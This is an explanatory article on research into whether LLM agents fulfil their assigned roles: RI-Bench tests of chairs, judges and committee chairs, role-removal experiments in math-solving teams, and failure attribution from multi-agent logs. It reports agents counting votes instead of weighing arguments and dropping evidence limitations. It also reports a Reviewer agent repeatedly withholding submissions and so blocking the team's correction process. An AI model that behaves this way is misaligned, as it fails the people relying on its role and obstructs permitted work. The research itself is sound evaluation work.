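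Reading a module's output often doesn't show whether the module does what its role name says. A tester can compare a prompted compression module's output with its input word by word. But a chair agent that weighed the arguments in four reviews and one that only counted the votes may write the same decision with equally good reasons. To tell them apart, the tester has to run the module on two inputs that differ in one property and see whether the output responds as the role requires. A reviewer of mathematical proofs, for example, should change its verdict when someone plants an error in the proof, but not when someone changes the author's name. Language models can also answer the same input differently on different runs, so the tester needs many pairs, and changes in the expected direction should clearly outnumber changes in the opposite direction.

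### Three duties of a senior agent

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, present RI-Bench, a test of this kind for agents that act on other agents' reports. RI stands for "role integrity", which means that an agent keeps to its role's responsibilities when it uses material from its subordinates. They chose three institutions whose public rules say what the senior person owes to that material:

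- *Weigh:* an area chair at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, should judge a paper by the strength of the reviewers' arguments, not by how many reviewers lean each way.
- *Verify:* a judge should check the lawyers' statements against the record.
- *Relay:* the chair of a UK parliamentary committee should report witnesses' evidence along with the limits they placed on it.

In the test of weighing, an area-chair agent reads a real paper, four reviews and the authors' reply, and makes a recommendation. A program-chair agent then reads the recommendation and the same material, and decides. A language model wrote the reviews. Some are specific and cite the paper's content, while others are generic. In the control version, three specific reviews argue for the decision that ICLR made and one generic review argues against it. In the adversarial version, three generic reviews argue against ICLR's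 decision and one specific review argues for it. Xie and colleagues count a decision that agrees with the generic majority as a failure.

To test verifying, they took real US Supreme Court cases and misstated one procedural fact in one side's arguments, such as what the lower court had decided. They left the record correct. In one version the false statement came from the side that won the real case, and in the other from the side that lost. A ruling fails if it repeats the false statement as true.

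To test relaying, RI-Bench takes one claim from each of two opposing witnesses and rewrites it to include two limitations, such as a small sample or a short time period. A report fails if it cites the claim but omits both limitations. Each inquiry has only one version, so this part of the benchmark checks the output against a known input rather than comparing two versions.

Eight models played the senior roles under two prompts. The plain prompt gave the task and named the role in a sentence as short as "You are the presiding Judge." The other prompt added a list of five to seven duties. Comparing results under the two prompts shows what a developer gains by spelling out a role. The study included 12,392 runs in all.

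| Model | Followed generic majority, plain prompt | Same decision from the paper alone | Followed generic majority, with duties | Dropped both limitations, plain prompt | Dropped both limitations, with duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% | 21% | 29% | 48% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43% | 29% | 23% | 65% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% | 40% | 30% | 44% | 26% |
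| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% | 36% | 36% | 45% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 35% | 25% | 34% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 42% | 27% | 60% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% | 25% | 33% | 57% | 34% |
| All models | 48% | 31% | 28% | 47% | 33% |

The table leaves out the judges because they rarely failed. Only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%) repeated the planted error, and three models wrote 81 of them. This doesn't show that the judges checked the record, because the cases are real and public and a model may have remembered what the lower court decided. The task also told the judge to state the lower court's decision, which would lead it to check the record whatever its role. The list of duties didn't change how often rulings repeated the error, but it raised the share that pointed out the lawyer's mistake from 9% to 25%.

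A single verdict on a role can mislead. For example, when the duties were spelled out, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B followed the generic majority much less often but dropped just as many limitations as before.

### What the reviews added to the paper

A chair that sides with the generic majority may have decided by reading the paper, so Xie and colleagues ran the same models on the papers without reviews or replies. Under the plain prompt, the models disagreed with ICLR's real decision on 31% of the papers, so an agent that ignored the reviews would have seemed to follow the majority 31% of the time. The reviews account for the other 17 percentage points.

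Claude Opus 5 sided with the generic majority exactly as often as it would have reached the same decision from the paper alone. It still took reviews into account, since its agreement with the real decision rose from 80% to 98% in the control version, where the majority gave specific arguments. This behavior is close to what the role requires. GLM-5.3 agreed with the real decision on 75% of the papers when it saw no reviews, but on only 29% when three generic reviews recommended the opposite decision.

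Compared with the control, the adversarial version changes the scores, the side each review takes and the amount of detail, so further controls separate these effects. Removing every score lowered majority following by only 3 points, so the models were responding mainly to the text. The size of the majority mattered more. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, chairs followed a generic majority of two to one in 28% of cases, three to one in 53% and four to one in 62%. With two reviews on each side, chairs tended to favour the side with specific reviews, even when it argued against the real decision.

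In an earlier design that changed only one property, Xie and colleagues kept the real three-to-one votes on 119 other papers, gave the specific reviews first to the majority and then to the minority, and checked whether the decision changed. Under the plain prompt, 691 of 711 pairs of decisions stayed the same. Of the 20 that changed, 12 moved towards the side that had gained the better arguments and 8 moved away from it, which could easily be chance. The chairs may have failed to weigh the arguments, but the real majority usually agreed with ICLR's decision, so they may instead have decided from the paper and had no reason to change their decisions.

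The program chair seems to have added little. Under the plain prompt, its decision matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 adversarial runs. When it was instructed to override recommendations that merely tallied votes, it still agreed in 891 of 939. The program chair may have deferred to the area chair, or the same model may have read the same material twice and made the same judgement. Giving the program chair a recommendation with the verdict reversed would distinguish between these explanations.

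### Side effects of spelling out the duties

The duties cut majority following from 48% to 28%, but they also changed sound decisions. In the control version, where the majority had the specific arguments, agreement with the majority fell from 99% to 91%, and from 99% to 84% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general reluctance to side with majorities.

That reluctance probably doesn't explain everything, because the duties reduced agreement with the generic majority by 20 points but with the specific majority by only 8. Chairs given the duties also reached ICLR's real decision in about 72% of adversarial runs, compared with 66% when they saw only the paper under the same prompt. The one specific review, or the authors' reply, may have helped them.

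With the duties, the committee chairs also cited more of the altered claims, 55% instead of 46%, so the rate of dropped limitations could have fallen because they cited different claims. Xie and colleagues checked this with the 723 claims that reports cited under both prompts. The rate also fell on those claims, from 46% to 33%, so citing different claims doesn't explain all of the improvement.

### How far to trust the scores

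A program reads the chair's decision from the last line of its output, so the weighing results don't depend on any judgement about wording. For the other two duties, the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash labels and quotes the relevant passage, and a program checks that the quote is genuine. Using a model here was reasonable because simple pattern matching would have counted 396 repeated errors instead of 111, mostly by mistaking rulings that quoted the error in order to reject it for rulings that repeated it.

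Three people labelled 100 rulings and 100 reports for comparison. The judge's agreement with their majority label, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.63 for rulings and 0.68 for reports. The majority confirmed only 5 of the 15 repeated errors that the judge marked in this sample, so the true rate is probably lower than 2.9%.

The annotators disagreed much more about lost limitations. In the sample, one judged that 14% of cited claims had lost them, and another judged that 85% had. For example, a witness might say that yields fell "in a survey of 40 farms in Wales", and the report might say that "some Welsh farmers" saw yields fall. One reader could think the report kept the limits, and another that it lost the sample size. Going by one annotator's judgments, the duties no longer benefited either judges or committee chairs. Xie and colleagues therefore use these rates to compare models and prompts,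 not to estimate how often committee chairs fail.

The weighing test has the opposite weakness. Its scoring is clear but its standard is not, because the ICLR decision it uses as a reference point may have been wrong. In a pilot with four papers, two annotators found the specific reviewer's points accurate more often than a generic reviewer's. But one annotator judged the majority's side better grounded on all four papers, and the other on three. A chair that sides with three vague reviewers may therefore have weighed the arguments correctly.

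The overall score averages the three rates:

RI = 1 − (majority following + error adoption + limitation loss) / 3.

Under the plain prompt, the score ranges from 0.55 for GLM-5.3 to 0.86 for Claude Opus 5. General ability alone doesn't explain the scores, since GLM-5.3 ranks third of the eight on a public index of model capability. Verification failures were rare for every model, so a third of the score hardly varies. Xie and colleagues caution that the score covers only these three failures and doesn't certify that an agent fulfilled the rest of its role. For example, a committee chair isn't penalized for leaving a claim out, and GPT-5.6 Luna cited little more than a quarter of the altered claims under the plain prompt.

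The score also depends on the *harness*, the software that runs the model and lets it open files. On a set of harder cases, the list of duties raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score by 0.26 in one harness and by 0.02 in another. A result for "DeepSeek as chair" may therefore not hold when the same prompt is used in a different harness.

### Removing the role text

RI-Bench doesn't test an agent without a role. An ordinary assistant asked to summarise the same evidence might drop as many limitations or more. Measuring the effect of a role's text requires removing that text while keeping everything else the same.

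In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) did this with a team of three agents that solved competition mathematics problems. The Planner breaks the problem down, the Executor works out an answer, and the Reviewer criticises the answer and decides whether to submit it. An outside evaluator that knows the correct answer passes or fails the submission, and gives a hint after a failure. The team has six rounds. In the version without roles, all three agents receive the same prompt: "You are one of three agents collaboratively solving this problem. Continue the work." The third agent still decides when to submit.

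Yang and colleagues first measured whether the roles produced a division of labour. They counted the first rounds in which each of the three agents gave its own final answer, which means the team was working as three solvers in a row. Across three models, this happened in at most 12.0% of first rounds with roles and at least 84.6% without them.

The role text clearly changed behaviour, though nearly all of the change came from one agent. The Executor gave an answer with or without roles, and the Reviewer often did too. The Planner almost never answered with its role prompt and nearly always answered without it. Its role prompt prohibited answering, while the shared prompt instructed every agent to give its current best answer, so the size of the effect depends partly on the shared prompt's instruction. The direction of the effect was the same under every definition of "giving an answer" that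 Yang and colleagues tried.

Dividing the work into roles did not improve first-answer accuracy, which was the same with and without roles for gemma-4, about the same for Llama-3.3, and five points higher without roles for gpt-oss. In each team, the same model played all three agents, so splitting the work gave the team no ability that a single agent lacked.

After a wrong first answer, the team with roles did worse. These are the results for gemma-4:

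| Measure | With roles | Without roles |
|---|---|---|
| First rounds in which all three agents gave an answer | 0% | 97% |
| Submissions per problem first answered wrongly | 1.27 | 3.20 |
| Wrong first answers later corrected | 22% | 61% |
| Final accuracy | 84.6% | 92.1% |

The Reviewer was the main suspected cause because it often refused to submit the team's answer. Each time it refused, the team missed a verdict and a hint. In a follow-up on 400 problems, Yang and colleagues kept every role prompt but submitted the answer in every round, whatever the Reviewer decided. The share of wrong answers that the team corrected rose from 20% to 61%. They ran this follow-up once, with one model, but the effect is large.

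A Reviewer that holds back a wrong answer is doing the job its label describes. Holding back wrong answers lowered the team's score here because submissions carried no penalty and each failure brought a hint from an evaluator that had the correct answer. The same strictness could be very useful if a wrong submission meant faulty software reaching customers.

Yang and colleagues also show how a role-removal experiment can go wrong. The agents normally received the evaluator's feedback through a slot in their role prompts, so deleting the prompts also removed the feedback. Gemma-4 corrected 22% of its wrong answers with roles and only 5% without them, which made the roles look very useful. Once the agents without roles could see the feedback, they corrected 61%. Anyone who removes a role prompt therefore needs to check what other information it contained.

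In a stricter version, the Planner had to fill in a form with no field for an answer, which was meant to make it impossible to leave its role. The Planner never gave an answer, but a language model that judged a sample of first rounds still found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of them. The Planner could do the whole calculation and present it as a plan. Between 8% and 17% of the runs in this version never finished because an agent kept breaking the format.

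### Titles and procedures

Unlike the Planner's prompt, a job title alone contains no instructions. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, found that adding a job title made almost no difference. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write programs that learn to make predictions from a table of data. Some prompts called the model a data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer, and others gave it no role. They also tried adding an expert's step-by-step procedure or a tool that describes the data. The scores are F1 out of 100 for the four datasets that involved sorting items into categories.

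| Added to the prompt | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| Title | 37.3 | 34.8–35.0 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 |
| Procedure | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| Procedure and title | 64.3–67.0 | 38.8–40.3 | 100.0 | 94.5–95.0 |
| Data tool | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 |
| Data tool and title | 62.0–78.6 | 18.7–32.7 | 38.9–41.0 | 64.6–65.7 |

On WiFi, all four titles gave the same score as no title, which suggests that the model wrote much the same program each time. The procedure brought large gains on three datasets without any title. The data tool helped on WiFi but lowered scores on EU-IT. Orogat and colleagues conclude that a role helps only when it constrains how the agent works.

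The gap between titles and procedures is large enough to be convincing, but the smaller differences aren't reliable. Orogat and colleagues ran each combination once, so the 17-point spread between titles on WiFi with the data tool could be chance. The perfect scores on Yelp are also suspicious, because predicting star ratings without a single error is unlikely unless some column in the data reveals the rating.

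### Changing behaviour without securing the duty

Role text transformed the Planner's behaviour, did nothing for the "engineer", and only partly improved the chairs. One reason is that the texts differed in how much they specified. The Planner's prompt banned a particular action that a model can easily recognise and avoid. The word "engineer" adds no instruction when the task already describes the program to write. The area chair's duties fall in between, because an instruction to judge arguments "by evidential quality, not by counting votes" gives the right goal, but the model still has to tell good evidence from bad.

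The experiments also measured different things. Orogat and colleagues scored only the finished program, so a title could have changed the model's explanations or comments without affecting the score. Yang and colleagues measured behaviour and results separately, and found that a large change in behaviour did not improve results. Xie and colleagues measured whether the agent met specific duties, but an agent acting as chair can weigh every argument properly and still reject a good paper.

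Combining the two designs would test the label itself. The tester would run each of the paired inputs, A and B, both with the role text and without it, and calculate

effect of the label = (response to A − response to B, with the role text) − (response to A − response to B, without it).

The effect of the list of duties can be calculated in a similar way from Xie and colleagues' results. Under the plain prompt, chairs agreed with ICLR's real decision in 99% of control runs and 52% of adversarial ones, so changing the reviews lowered agreement by 47 points. With the duties added, agreement was 91% and 72%, a difference of 19 points. The list therefore reduced the influence of the reviews by 28 points. Nobody has published the matching figure for the title "area chair", which would require giving the same reviews to a model with no role.

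### Reading the logs afterwards

Most developers wait for a system to fail and then read its log to find out why, rather than running paired tests. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) made this more systematic. From 150 logs, they and their expert annotators derived 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Annotators agreed closely on the types, with a kappa of 0.88. A language model then labelled a larger collection, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts at 1,642 logs from seven systems.

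One of the failure types is "disobey role specification". In ChatDev, a simulated software company, the agent labelled chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive. Cemri and colleagues report that a fix to the workflow raised task success by 9.4%. Such breaches seem rare. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same list of failure types, reports a prevalence of 1.5% for this one and 15.7% for agents repeating steps.

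That low figure is consistent with the high failure rates in RI-Bench, because some failures are harder for annotators to see than others. An annotator can see that a product officer has broken a rule by ending a meeting. But a chair that counts votes still writes a normal-looking review, so an annotator couldn't detect the failure without knowing how the chair would have treated different reviews.

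Developers also want to know which agent caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would have turned the team's failure into success. If a log contains several, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total applying this definition to failures from 127 systems. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial labels and settled those by discussion.

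Language models did poorly at the same task. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. But a stronger model won't remove all the difficulty, because some failures have more than one reasonable explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticises existing tests for assuming that each failure has a single correct cause, and *MAESTRO* (2026) found that model judges disagreed about the cause of a failure even when given the same outputs.

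Correctly identifying which agent caused a failure wouldn't show whether that agent's label is accurate. Suppose an Executor makes an arithmetic mistake and the Reviewer approves it. Correcting either step would have saved the answer, but the rule picks the earlier one, so it attributes the failure to the Executor, which was doing the job it is named for, though badly. The Reviewer's failure to review goes unrecorded, and this will happen whenever an agent's job is to catch other agents' mistakes. Failure logs also omit cases in which an agent neglected its job but the team still succeeded.

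Logs are more useful in bulk than one at a time. In one system with several specialised agents, every method that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors, although the methods were often wrong about single cases. A developer can use such counts to decide which agent to test first. If a reviewer agent seems from the logs to approve too much, the developer can then give it the same answers with and without a planted error and see whether its approval changes.
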